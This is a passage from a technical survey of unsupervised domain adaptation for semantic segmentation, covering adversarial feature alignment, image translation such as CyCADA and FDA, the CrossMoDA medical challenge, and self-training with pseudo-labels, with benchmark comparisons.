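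| Schwonberg and Gottschalk | Classic, foundation models | Out of scope, since it uses target images |

The reviews disagree about how to classify AdaptSegNet because it has two discriminators. One receives the final segmentation map, and the other receives a map predicted from an earlier layer's features. Both maps are outputs in one sense, but the second discriminator also trains the earlier features directly. A claim that one level of adaptation works better than another therefore depends partly on how the review classifies the methods.

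### Which groups score best

For adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes with ResNet-101, Schwonberg and colleagues found that the best purely input-level method scored 47.2 mIoU. No purely feature-level method reached 50, and the best purely output-level method scored 52.6. Hybrids ranged from around 45 to over 60.

This doesn't prove that combining levels is what helps, because all the 2022 methods in the review are hybrids, so the group also benefits from the newest training techniques. Results vary widely among hybrids, which suggests that the choice of parts matters a great deal.

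Hybrids can also be hard to use. ProDA, one of the strongest on ResNet-101, has four training stages, and another hybrid, MFA, applies six self-training losses in its second stage. Each stage and loss adds settings to choose. Researchers often tune these settings with target labels, which a team with only unlabelled target images doesn't have. Schwonberg and colleagues suspect that such tuning is one reason many methods that do well on synthetic-to-real benchmarks struggle to adapt from Cityscapes to ACDC's bad-weather and night scenes.

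### From alignment to self-training to foundation models

The reviews show the field moving from adversarial alignment toward self-training. Adversarial alignment takes up much of the 2020 review by Toldo and colleagues. In the table by Csurka and colleagues, self-training appears in only one of the methods from 2018 but in five of the eight from 2021. A year later, Liu and colleagues wrote that self-training had overtaken adversarial training on several tasks.

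Network design then became more important. Csurka and colleagues knew of no transformer-based method for adapting segmentation models when they submitted their review. In 2023, Schwonberg and colleagues reported that DAFormer, which combines a transformer with self-training, had beaten ProDA by more than ten points.

Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe how the latest methods use foundation models. Classic domain generalisation tries to learn robust features from the source images. The newer methods assume that pretraining has already produced such features and try to preserve them while the model learns to segment. Many freeze the pretrained weights and train only small added modules.

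Small and rare classes have remained difficult. *Recent Advances in Deep Domain Adaptation Research for Semantic Segmentation* reports that accuracy reaches 98% for large classes such as roads and buildings but is much lower for pedestrians and traffic lights, even after adaptation. The review also says that adaptation doesn't improve small classes, which is probably too strong. The best transformer methods gain about 30 points in mean IoU over 19 classes, and improvements on roads and buildings alone could hardly account for that.

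The reviews give several reasons for the difficulty:

- Aligning all pixels together favours the classes that cover most of the image.
- Self-training can reinforce early mistakes, and rare classes have more of them.
- Training that rewards confident predictions gives the strongest signal where the model is already nearly certain, as Toldo and colleagues explain.
- Many papers shrink the images. At half the original width, a traffic light 16 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide.

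### Where the reviews disagree

Liu and colleagues consider concept shift uncommon in popular segmentation tasks and treat the term for differing labels in their error bound as negligible. Schwonberg and colleagues count concept shift among the usual components of a domain gap and give the example of a synthetic car that looks like a real truck. Driving datasets have conflicting labelling rules for kerbs and pickups, which supports Schwonberg and colleagues' view. A team that assumes concept shift is rare may blame the adaptation method for errors that come from the labels.

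The reviews also credit different causes for the field's progress. *Recent Advances in Deep Domain Adaptation Research for Semantic Segmentation* calls new training strategies the main driver, while Schwonberg and Gottschalk emphasise architectures and pretraining. There is evidence for both views. On ResNet models, GTA5-to-Cityscapes scores rose from 36.6 without adaptation to 42.4 with AdaptSegNet and 57.5 with ProDA, gains that a new backbone can't explain. But progress on ResNet-101 later slowed, and the next large gains came with new backbones.

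### How to read a comparison table

Schwonberg and Gottschalk's table is useful because it lists each method's backbone and pretraining. The selection below shows models trained on GTA5 and their mean mIoU over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. MiT-B5 is the SegFormer backbone, and ViT-L is a large vision transformer.

| Method | Backbone | Pretraining | Mean mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 47.1 |
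| CSDS | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 48.0 |
| DGinStyle | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 46.6 |
| HRDA | MiT-B5 | ImageNet | 55.9 |
| DGinStyle | MiT-B5 | ImageNet | 57.8 |
| DIDEX | MiT-B5 | ImageNet | 59.7 |
| Rein | ViT-L | DINOv2 | 64.3 |
| SoRA | ViT-L | DINOv2 | 68.3 |

DGinStyle appears with two backbones, so it gives the best estimate of the backbone's effect. Replacing ResNet-101 with MiT-B5 raised its score by 11.2 points. Methods that share a backbone differ much less. DGinStyle leads HRDA by 1.9 points, and SoRA leads Rein by 4.0. SoRA leads CSDS by 20.3 points, and a reader who compared only those two might credit the whole lead to the method. The MiT-B5 and ViT-L rows differ in both backbone and pretraining, so they can't separate the two effects.

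Extra data can also make a method look better. DGinStyle and DIDEX use image generators trained on real photographs, and CSDS takes styles from ImageNet photographs. Schwonberg and Gottschalk warn that such methods have a significant advantage in a benchmark meant to use only synthetic source images. A team that only wants a working model may not mind, but it would still benefit from knowing whether the improvement comes from the method or the extra data.

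The table has no columns for image resolution or training schedule, though Schwonberg and colleagues found that UDA papers differ widely in both. Most shrink Cityscapes images to 1024 × 512, but some use 1344 × 576, which has 48% more pixels. Some train on whole images and others on crops, and training can last up to about 250,000 steps. Few papers measure how much these choices contribute.

Subtracting the source-only score removes part of the backbone's effect. ProDA scored 57.5 with ResNet-101, and MIC, a later self-training method, scored 75.9 with a transformer. Typical source-only scores for the two backbones are 36.6 and 45.6, so about 9 of the 18.4 points between ProDA and MIC were there before adaptation. The other 9 or so can't all be credited to MIC's training method, because MIC builds on HRDA, which uses high-resolution crops, and transformers also seem to gain more from adaptation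 than ResNets do.

Reported gains over a source-only baseline can also mislead. For DDB, a ResNet-101 method, the reported gain was 30.6 points, compared with about 22 for similarly accurate methods. Schwonberg and colleagues attribute the difference to DDB's weaker baseline. The most useful comparison is between an adapted model and a source-only model that the same team trained with the same backbone, resolution, augmentations and schedule.

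Some scores don't belong in the same ranking. *Recent Advances in Deep Domain Adaptation Research for Semantic Segmentation* highlights MADA's 64.9 on Cityscapes, but MADA uses active learning, which selects target images for people to label. The review also compares a "ResNet series" with a "DeepLab series", although DeepLab is a segmentation network that often has a ResNet backbone. With SYNTHIA as the source, some papers average over 13 classes and others over 16, and the 16-class scores are about 7 to 9 points lower.

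A lead of less than a point deserves little weight unless the researchers repeated the training, because the random seed can change the result. Papers often report only one run.

### What the scores leave out

Most papers report the best of many versions of the model saved during training, often chosen with the same labelled Cityscapes images used for the final score. Schwonberg and colleagues criticise this at length, but the other reviews mostly take the published scores at face value. A team without target labels can't choose a version this way and may end up with a worse version of the same model.

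Reviews of UDA also include little on how adapted models perform outside their target domain. That performance could matter more to a carmaker than the benchmark score, because its cars drive in many cities and kinds of weather. Adapting a model to each setting and checking its safety separately would be expensive, so Schwonberg and colleagues suggest that domain generalisation may be more promising at large scale.

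Even less attention goes to whether users could notice an adapted model's failures. Schwonberg and colleagues found only two established ways of evaluating adaptation: mIoU and t-SNE plots, which draw the network's features as points in two dimensions. Neither measures whether confidence falls where the model is wrong. A t-SNE plot can be falsely reassuring, because perfectly matched features can still lead to wrong predictions, as in the earlier example of the shifted intervals.

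### A guide by available data

The available data usually narrow the choice more than the benchmark rankings do. These are reasonable starting points:

| Source images | Target images | Target labels | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | None yet | None | Domain generalisation with a strong pretrained backbone |
| Kept | In bulk | None | Self-training, compared with a source-only model on the same backbone |
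| Not kept | In bulk | None | Source-free adaptation |
| Kept or not | One by one | None | The unadapted model, then cautious test-time adaptation |
| Kept | In bulk | A few | Training on the labels from both domains, then adding unlabelled images |
| Not kept | In bulk | A few | Fine-tuning the existing model on some of the labels |

**If the source images are still available and there are many target images**, self-training is a better first choice than adversarial training, which is very sensitive to its settings. Self-training needs fairly good initial predictions, so if the source-only model gets most pixels of an important class wrong, a stronger backbone should come first.

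If the source images were not kept, the only information left about the source is in the model's weights and normalisation statistics. The team can't retrain on source labels to stop the model from losing what it learned, so they should keep a copy of the original model to return to.

**When target images arrive one by one**, each one provides little information about the new domain, and a bad update can affect later predictions. If the application allows it, the team can collect images for a week and adapt the model offline. This turns the problem into one of the bulk cases and lets the team test the new model before using it.

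Schwonberg and colleagues advise using any target labels for training, and argue that labelling a few images can match or beat UDA. Their review includes no experiment that tests this, and the result probably depends on the shift and on which images the team labels. The team should still keep some labels out of training to check whether the new model is better than the old one.

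## Aligning features and translating images

Until about 2020, much of the research on adaptation for segmentation tried to make the two domains look alike, either in the network's features or in the images. Self-training has since replaced this approach at the top of the street-scene benchmarks. But newer methods still use parts of the older ones, and image translation did very well in a large medical imaging challenge.

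### Losses that pull features together

A *discrepancy loss* penalises differences between source and target features. In each training step, the network computes features for some source images and some target images, and training minimises

L = L_task(source) + λ · D(source features, target features)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the source labels, D measures how far apart the two sets of features are, and λ sets the weight of D. D can be, for example, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), computed on features instead of images.

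The simplest D is the distance between the average features, but it can miss a large difference. Suppose a feature is 0 for half of the source images and 1 for the other half, but 0.5 for every target image. The averages are equal, so the loss is zero, although no target image has the same feature value as any source image. Other losses also compare correlations between features or higher-order statistics. Yang and Soatto (2020) warn in *FDA* that even minimising MMD doesn't guarantee alignment, because such measures have limited expressiveness.

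### DANN and the gradient reversal layer

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, replaced the fixed formula for D with a domain classifier that learns alongside the main network. Their model, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), has three parts: a feature extractor with weights θf, a label predictor with weights θy and a domain classifier with weights θd. The objective is

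E(θf, θy, θd) = Σ L_y (source images) − λ Σ L_d (all images)

L_y is the loss for predicting labels and L_d the loss for predicting domains. Training adjusts θf and θy to minimise E, and θd to maximise it. Because of the minus sign, maximising E over θd makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising E over θf pushes the feature extractor towards features that make that classifier less accurate.

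Domain-adversarial training is based on Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) estimates the divergence between the domains as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of images a domain classifier gets wrong. An error of 5% gives 1.8, and random guessing, with an error of 50%, gives 0.

Ordinary training software minimises one loss for all weights, so it can't solve this problem directly. Ganin and Lempitsky's solution was the *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. One training step then works as follows:

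1. Take 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images, and run them all through the feature extractor.
2. Send the source features to the label predictor and compute L_y. Send all 128 sets of features to the domain classifier and compute L_d.
3. Change the label predictor's weights to reduce L_y and the domain classifier's weights to reduce L_d.
4. Reverse the domain classifier's gradient and add it to the label predictor's. With learning rate μ, the feature extractor's weights change by θf ← θf − μ (∂L_y/∂θf − λ ∂L_d/∂θf).

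A network with one weight in each part shows the effect. Suppose the feature extractor multiplies its input by w = 0.5, so a target image with the value 2 has the feature f = 1. The domain classifier, whose weight is b, computes the probability that the image comes from the target as 1 / (1 + exp(−bf)). With b = 1, this is 73.1%. After one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, b rises to 1.027, which by itself would raise the probability. But the reversed gradient lowers w to 0.446, and the probability drops to 71.4%. Without the reversal, w would have risen to 0.554 and the probability to 75.7%.

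Early in training, the domain classifier's signal is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually from 0 towards 1, using λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1, where p is the completed share of training. They tested DANN on digits and traffic signs:

| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → the same digits over photographs | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
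| Computer-generated numbers → photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

DANN did not help in the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers. A network trained only on handwritten digits produced clearly separate features for the two domains, while the features from one trained on the more varied house numbers overlapped much more. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest that this explains why DANN helped in only one direction.

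They also compared DANN with an earlier method that matches average features, using the same network design. When the source was Amazon product pictures and the target was webcam images of office objects, DANN scored 67.3% and the earlier method 59.4%. However, unlike the earlier method, DANN trained on all the unlabelled target images, so its loss function may not explain the whole lead.

### From features to segmentation maps

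In 2016, Judy Hoffman and colleagues brought adversarial alignment to segmentation with *FCNs in the Wild*. They applied DANN's idea to the features at each image location and added constraints on the predicted classes. Their model scored 27.1 mIoU on the shift from GTA5 to Cityscapes with VGG-16, an older convolutional backbone. In *CyCADA* (2017), Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues measured 17.9 for a source-only model with the same backbone.

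Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, argued for aligning segmentation maps instead of features. A pixel's features describe its appearance, shape and context, and much of that differs between a game and a photograph. The segmentation maps have more in common, because both have the sky at the top, the road at the bottom and cars on the road. They are also much simpler, with 19 numbers per pixel, one for each Cityscapes class. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a discriminator is less effective for matching the domains when it uses high-dimensional features, because it can easily tell the two domains apart.

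Their method, AdaptSegNet, trains the segmentation network on source labels as usual. It also runs a target image through the network and passes the resulting class probabilities Pₜ to the discriminator, which estimates at each location the probability D(Pₜ) that the map comes from the source. The segmentation network then minimises an additional loss:

L_adv = −Σ log D(Pₜ)

The sum runs over all locations. The loss is low when the target's map looks like a source map. Developers discard the discriminator after training, so the adapted model needs no extra computation at inference.

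Tsai and colleagues compared this with feature alignment on a ResNet-101, using four values of the adversarial loss weight λ. The source-only model scored 36.6 and a model trained on Cityscapes labels scored 65.1.

| Aligned | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 35.3 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Segmentation maps | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

Feature alignment beat the source-only model at only one of the four settings, and a team without target labels would have had no direct way to tell which. Aligning the maps helped at all four. The second discriminator, which receives a map predicted from an earlier layer, raised the score from 41.4 to 42.4. Switching the discriminator's loss from cross-entropy to squared error raised it to 44.1, so this small change helped more than the second discriminator.

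Some classes got worse even though the average improved. With two discriminators, IoU rose from 49.9 to 73.7 for cars and from 16.8 to 36.0 for pavements, but it fell for poles, traffic signs, trains and bicycles, with bicycles dropping from 36.0 to 28.1. Tsai and colleagues note that small objects such as poles and signs are harder to adapt because they easily merge with the background. Gains were also smaller between real cities, where the shift is smaller. Adapting a Cityscapes model to Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei added between 2.2 and 3.4 points.

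### Why adversarial training is unstable

In ordinary training, developers can watch one loss fall. Adversarial training has two networks with opposite goals, so an improvement in one raises the other's loss, and training can move away from the solution. Suppose one network chooses w to minimise the product wb, and the other chooses b to maximise it. The solution is w = b = 0. With simultaneous steps of size μ, w becomes w − μb and b becomes b + μw, which multiplies w² + b² by 1 + μ² every time. The pair therefore circles the solution at a growing distance, and with μ = 0.1 it is about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps as it started. Real networks have the same conflict, though their other losses can counteract this effect.

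The signal can also vanish. In the DANN example, the gradient that reaches the feature is proportional to 1 minus the domain classifier's probability for the correct domain. That factor is 0.27 when the probability is 73% but only 0.001 when it is 99.9%, so the feature extractor may receive almost no signal if the domains look very different at the start. AdaptSegNet's loss avoids this problem because its gradient is strongest when the discriminator's probability that a map comes from the target is close to 1. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a similar loss but saw no significant improvement in their experiments.

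### Translating images with CyCADA

CyCADA also changes the images themselves. A generator network, G, turns each game frame into an image in the style of Cityscapes, and a discriminator compares the results with real photographs. The segmentation network then trains on the translated frames with their original labels. This works only if the translation leaves every object in place, which the discriminator's loss doesn't require, so Hoffman and colleagues add two more losses.

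The *cycle consistency loss* needs another generator, F, which translates from target to source. An image translated there and back should match the original:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(xₛ)) − xₛ‖₁ + E‖G(F(xₜ)) − xₜ‖₁

The *semantic consistency loss* uses a classifier f trained on the source, with its weights fixed. The class ŷ(x) that f predicts for an image before translation serves as the label afterwards:

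L_sem = E ℓ(f(G(xₛ)), ŷ(xₛ)) + E ℓ(f(F(xₜ)), ŷ(xₜ))

Cycle consistency alone can't preserve the classes. If G turned every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 3, and F did the reverse, the cycle loss would be zero. Hoffman and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they translated house numbers into handwritten digits without the semantic loss. The translated images often showed a convincing digit of the wrong class, but the reverse translation restored the original. Adding the semantic loss fixed this, although they show the improvement only through examples and don't report how often each version failed. With the semantic loss but no cycle loss, some digits still changed class because the fixed classifier made mistakes.

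For street scenes, Hoffman and colleagues left out the semantic loss because they didn't have enough memory to hold the generators, the discriminators and an additional segmentation network at once. They first translated the GTA5 frames, then trained the segmentation network on the translated frames, and finally aligned its features for those frames with its features for real photographs. The table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes for VGG-16 and for DRN-26, a newer convolutional network.

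| Method | VGG-16 | DRN-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 17.9 | 21.7 |
| Feature alignment | 29.2 | 31.7 |
| Translation | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| Both | 35.4 | 39.5 |
| Trained on Cityscapes labels | 60.3 | 67.4 |

Translation accounted for most of the gain, and feature alignment added another 0.6 to 2.5 points. CyCADA gained 17.5 points in total with VGG-16, compared with AdaptSegNet's 5.8 with ResNet-101, but much of that difference comes from CyCADA's weak baseline. With VGG-16 and one discriminator, AdaptSegNet scored 35.0, almost the same as CyCADA.

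Hoffman and colleagues describe the adapted model as nearly closing the gap in pixel accuracy. Adaptation raised accuracy from 54.0% to 83.6%, about three quarters of the way to the 93.1% reached by the model trained on Cityscapes labels. Measured by mIoU, the adapted model closed only about two fifths of the gap, because some rare classes barely improved. The IoU for trains reached 4.5, and the IoU for bicycles stayed at 0.

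People can look at translated images, which is one advantage of translation. CyCADA's translator muted the game's vivid colours and smoothed its rough roads. It also tended to add a bonnet ornament at the bottom of the picture. Hoffman and colleagues take the ornament as a sign that the translation is realistic, but the original game frame didn't contain one. They recommend inspecting images as a sanity check, but this can't guarantee that segmentation has improved.

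### Swapping low frequencies

Yang and Soatto showed that much of this benefit is available without training a translator. Their method, *Fourier domain adaptation* (FDA), uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The low frequencies describe slow changes across the image, such as overall brightness and colour, while the phases largely determine where edges are. FDA therefore takes the low-frequency amplitudes from a target image and everything else from a source image:

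1. Pick a random source image and a random target image, and bring both to the same height H and width W. Keep pixel values between 0 and 255.
2. Apply the fast Fourier transform to each colour channel of both images, arrange the result with the lowest frequency in the centre, and separate amplitudes from phases.
3. Replace the source amplitudes with the target amplitudes in a central rectangle that extends βH up and down and βW to each side.
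4. Combine the new amplitudes with the unchanged source phases and apply the inverse transform.
5. Train the segmentation network on the result with the original source labels.

As a formula, where A and Φ are the amplitude and phase, ℱ⁻¹ is the inverse transform, and M is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside:

x(s→t) = ℱ⁻¹([M · A(xₜ) + (1 − M) · A(xₛ), Φ(xₛ)])

For an image of 1024 × 512 pixels and β = 0.01, the rectangle covers 21 × 11 frequencies, or about 0.04% of the total. With β = 0.09 it covers about 3%. A larger β brings the image closer to the target's style but creates visible artefacts, so Yang and Soatto kept β at or below 0.15.

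With β = 0.09, the swap alone gave 44.6 mIoU on Cityscapes with a ResNet-101, compared with 42.7 for CyCADA and 41.4 for AdaptSegNet with one discriminator. Adding a loss that favours confident predictions on target images raised this to 45.0. Averaging the predictions of three networks trained with different values of β raised it to 46.8, and two rounds of self-training with these averages raised it to 50.5. A large part of the published result therefore comes from averaging and self-training rather than from the swap.

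FDA is also easy to tune. Its first-round scores stayed between 44.6 and 45.0 across the three values of β, whereas scores for feature alignment in AdaptSegNet's experiments varied by 6.5 points with the loss weight. With SYNTHIA as the source, FDA's mean over 13 classes was 52.5, compared with 51.4 for BDL, which combines a trained translator with self-training. But FDA did worse than BDL on some classes, scoring 79.3 against 86.0 on roads and 61.7 against 79.2 on vegetation.

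FDA corrects differences in colour, lighting and camera, but it can't make a game's car models match real cars or change how often each class appears.

### The CrossMoDA challenge

Translation suits medical scans when two types of scan show the same anatomy with different contrast. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022) reports on a competition that tested this. The patients had vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve between the inner ear and the brain. Doctors usually monitor it with T1 MRI scans taken after injecting a contrast agent, but they are increasingly interested in high-resolution T2 scans, which need no injection.

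The organisers provided 105 T1 scans with outlines of the tumour and the two cochleas (the hearing organs), and 105 unpaired T2 scans without outlines. Sixteen teams submitted methods, which the organisers tested on 137 further T2 scans. The table compares the best median Dice score for each structure with the score of a model trained on labelled T2 scans.

| Structure | Best adapted model | Trained on T2 labels |
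|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.884 | 0.925 |
| Cochleas | 0.857 | 0.877 |

All the top teams translated the labelled T1 scans into artificial T2 scans and used them to train a segmentation network. The winners also trained their translator to predict the outlines of the tumour and cochleas, which helped it preserve both structures. They then improved the segmentation network with several rounds of self-training on the real T2 scans. Entries that used gradient reversal scored close to zero on the tumour. The teams also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the weak results of feature alignment on street scenes.

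The 2021 challenge was easy in some ways, because all the scans came from one site and the domains differed almost only in scan type. *A domain adaptation benchmark for T1-weighted brain magnetic resonance image segmentation* also calls the task "a problem with limited practical applicability". Later editions were harder. According to *Learning Site-specific Styles for Multi-institutional Unsupervised Cross-modality Domain Adaptation* (2023), the 2022 challenge added scans from another scanner. In 2023, the data came from several institutions, and teams had to separate the parts of the tumour inside and outside the ear canal.

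### Tumours that translation adds or removes

Every patient in the 2021 challenge had a tumour, so tumours were equally common in both domains. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested translation between two types of brain MRI when tumour rates differ. They used 1,700 simulated image slices, half with a tumour. For CycleGAN, the unpaired translation method on which CyCADA builds, they kept the share of slices with tumours at 50% in the source and varied it from 0% to 100% in the target, in 11 steps. A separate classifier then judged whether each of 300 translated test slices showed a tumour.

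The more tumours the target set contained, the more the classifier found in the translated images. CycleGAN removed tumours when the target set had only healthy slices, and added them to healthy brains when every target slice had a tumour. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so its counts are rough, but the example images and comparisons with the true scans show the same effect.

If 50% of source scans and none of the target scans show a tumour, the discriminator can easily recognise translated images with tumours as artificial, so its loss, working as designed, pushes the translator to remove them. The cycle loss should prevent this, because the reverse translator needs to restore the tumours. But *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes how CycleGAN can hide features of the source image in the translated one. The reverse translator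 can then use this hidden signal to restore a tumour that isn't visible in the translated image.

Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated images directly, but they don't discourage using them as training data. That use is also risky. If the translator removes a tumour, the original outline marks healthy tissue as tumour. If it adds one elsewhere, the added tumour has no label, so the segmentation network learns to ignore it. The network may then fail on real scans even though its training images look realistic.

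Cohen and colleagues also trained a translator without a discriminator, using paired scans of the same brains and a loss that compares each translated pixel with the real one. It changed tumours the least, although it couldn't translate them properly when its training scans contained none. Paired scans are rarely available in UDA, but the source scans do come with tumour outlines. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests an additional reconstruction loss inside the outlined region, which has a similar purpose to the winning translator at CrossMoDA. This protects the labelled tumours but doesn't necessarily stop the translator from adding new ones. A hospital that knows how common tumours are in its target scans can also select source scans with about the same share, which removes the main reason the translator adds or erases tumours.

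### Aligning class by class

Matching whole distributions can pair the wrong classes, whether the method aligns features or images. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a target car whose features match those of a source bicycle. *Class-wise alignment* instead compares cars with cars and bicycles with bicycles, using inferred classes for the target.

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) aligns features using two label predictors that share a feature extractor. Both predictors first learn the source labels. Then, with the features fixed, they learn to disagree as much as possible on target images while staying accurate on the source, which identifies target images near the boundaries between classes. Finally, the feature extractor learns to reduce the disagreement, which moves the features of those images towards one class or another. A gradient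 reversal layer can combine the three steps into one, and this version worked about as well on street scenes.

CLAN, a 2019 method, applies a similar idea to AdaptSegNet. It weakens the adversarial loss on pixels where two label predictors agree, assuming that those pixels are already in the right class. In the comparisons by Yang and Soatto, CLAN scored 36.6 against AdaptSegNet's 35.0 from GTA5 with a VGG-16, and 47.8 against 46.7 over 13 classes from SYNTHIA with a ResNet-101. Class-wise alignment therefore seems to have helped, but only by one or two points.

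CLAN can't correct a mistake that both predictors share. If both label most rider pixels "car", as in the earlier three-class example, CLAN barely adjusts the features of those pixels, while a method that aligns each predicted class separately would pull them towards the features of cars.

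## Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training makes no attempt to match the two domains. The basic procedure is:

1. Train a model on the labelled source images.
2. Run it on the target images and record each pixel's predicted class and confidence.
3. Keep the predictions with a confidence above a threshold, say 0.9, as pseudo-labels, and ignore the other pixels.
4. Train on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together.
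5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

The loss in step 4 is L = L_S + λ L_T, where L_S is the ordinary loss on the source labels. For a kept pixel with pseudo-label ŷ, the target loss is −log p(ŷ), so it falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the class it already predicted.

This can help because the network learns what real roads and cars look like from the pixels it labels confidently, and it may then recognise harder examples. Errors can also accumulate, which Englert and colleagues name as a limitation when they describe a version with a single round of labelling, which they call naive. The theory discussed earlier guarantees an improvement only if, among other things, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong.

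### Entropy minimisation as soft self-training

Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *ADVENT*, started from an observation about source-only models. On source images, a map of the model's entropy looks like a line drawing, because the model is unsure only at the borders of objects. On target images, the map is noisy and high over large areas. They therefore added a loss that penalises entropy on the target:

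L_ent = −(1 / log K) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the probability of class k at pixel i, and K is the number of classes. The pseudo-label loss for the same pixel is −Σₖ ŷₖ log pₖ, where ŷₖ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. Replacing ŷₖ with pₖ gives the entropy loss, apart from the constant. Entropy minimisation is therefore self-training with soft labels, which weight each class by its current probability.

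The soft version needs no confidence threshold. Vu and colleagues even found cases in which training on the most uncertain pixels worked better, which contradicts the usual reason for having a threshold. Their loss can favour easy classes, however, so they sometimes added a penalty when a class nearly disappears from the predictions:

L_cp = Σₖ max(0, μ · (share of class k in the source labels) − (average pₖ in the target image))

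If riders cover 0.6% of source pixels and μ is 0.5, the penalty applies when the average probability of "rider" falls below 0.3%. This penalty helps only if riders are about as common in the target as in the source.

### How a doubtful mistake becomes a confident one

Suppose a pixel shows pavement, but the model gives road a probability of 0.6 and pavement 0.4. The pixel's pseudo-label is "road", and training can reduce the loss on this pixel only by raising the probability of road. With two classes, that probability is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the road score minus the pavement score. At p = 0.6, z is 0.41, and the gradient of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 = −0.4. A step of size 1 therefore raises z to 0.81 and p to 0.69. After ten such steps, p is 0.91.

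The model learns its own mistake, which is called *confirmation bias*. Entropy minimisation pushes in the same direction but more gently, with a gradient of about −0.10 at p = 0.6. In a real network, all pixels share the same weights, so correct labels on similar pieces of pavement may pull this pixel's prediction back, while wrong ones will push it further. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude the pixel at first, but training on other mislabelled pavement could later raise its confidence above the threshold.

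Self-training seriously weakens confidence as a warning signal. Before adaptation, when the pixel's confidence was 0.6, a rule that sends doubtful regions to a person would have caught the error, but at 0.91 the pixel passes. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the share of predictions above a threshold, would now count the pixel toward its accuracy estimate if the threshold were 0.9. Self-training lowers uncertainty on the target whether or not the predictions improve, so low entropy after adaptation is weak evidence of accuracy. A team could keep the unadapted model and check the places where it was unsure, but that would also flag many pixels that adaptation has corrected.

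### Four remedies

A single confidence threshold keeps mostly pseudo-labels from common, easy classes. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Deep Neural-Network* (2023) describes *class-balanced self-training* (CBST), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which controls the share of pseudo-labels kept from each class. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pixels "road", 90% of them with a confidence above 0.9, and 1,000 pixels "rider", 2% of them above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 keeps 90,000 road pixels and 20 rider pixels. Keeping the most confident 20% of each class gives 20,000 road pixels and 200 rider pixels, but the extra rider labels have lower confidence and may be wrong more often. *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses class-balanced pseudo-labels and keeps 20% of pixels. CBST scored 45.9 mIoU when adapting from GTA5 to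 Cityscapes, and *Segmenting across places* (2022) reports that it was one of the two best methods on a benchmark of satellite images.

The second remedy changes who does the labelling. A *teacher* network produces the pseudo-labels and a *student* network trains on them. The teacher has the same design, but its weights φ are a running average of the student's weights θ:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

The starting weights still make up half of the teacher after 69 steps when α = 0.99, and after 693 steps when α = 0.999. A brief swing in the student therefore barely affects the labels. The labels also improve continuously rather than in separate rounds. The teacher usually labels the original image while the student trains on a version that is blurred or has altered colours, so the student has to give the same answer under harder conditions. Averaging can't remove a mistake that the student keeps making.

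DACS, a 2021 method, mixes the domains within one image. It picks half of the classes in a source image, cuts out their pixels and pastes them into a target image. With a mask M that is 1 on the pasted pixels,

x_mix = M ⊙ xₛ + (1 − M) ⊙ xₜ and y_mix = M ⊙ yₛ + (1 − M) ⊙ ŷₜ

Part of every mixed image then has correct labels. For example, a correctly labeled rider from the game may appear on a real German street that still has pseudo-labels. DACS reached 52.1 mIoU, although its IoU for the train class was 0. *DAFormer* repeated the method with its own training settings and reported 54.2 mIoU.

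ProDA, also from 2021, corrects the pseudo-labels with *prototypes*, the average features of each class. If a pixel's features lie close to the pavement prototype, ProDA gives more weight to "pavement". The pixel with probabilities of 0.6 for road and 0.4 for pavement might get weights of 0.3 and 0.7 from its distances to the prototypes. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives 0.18 and 0.28, so the pseudo-label changes to "pavement". ProDA keeps the original probabilities fixed while the prototypes change, which stops the labels from simply following the network's growing confidence.

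ProDA scored 57.5, but prototypes can reflect the teacher's mistakes. Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) point out in *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that prototypes usually start from a model trained on the source and then depend on the teacher's predictions. If the teacher labels most riders "person", the features of those riders go into the average for "person" instead of "rider".

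### DAFormer: a better network and early practice on rare classes

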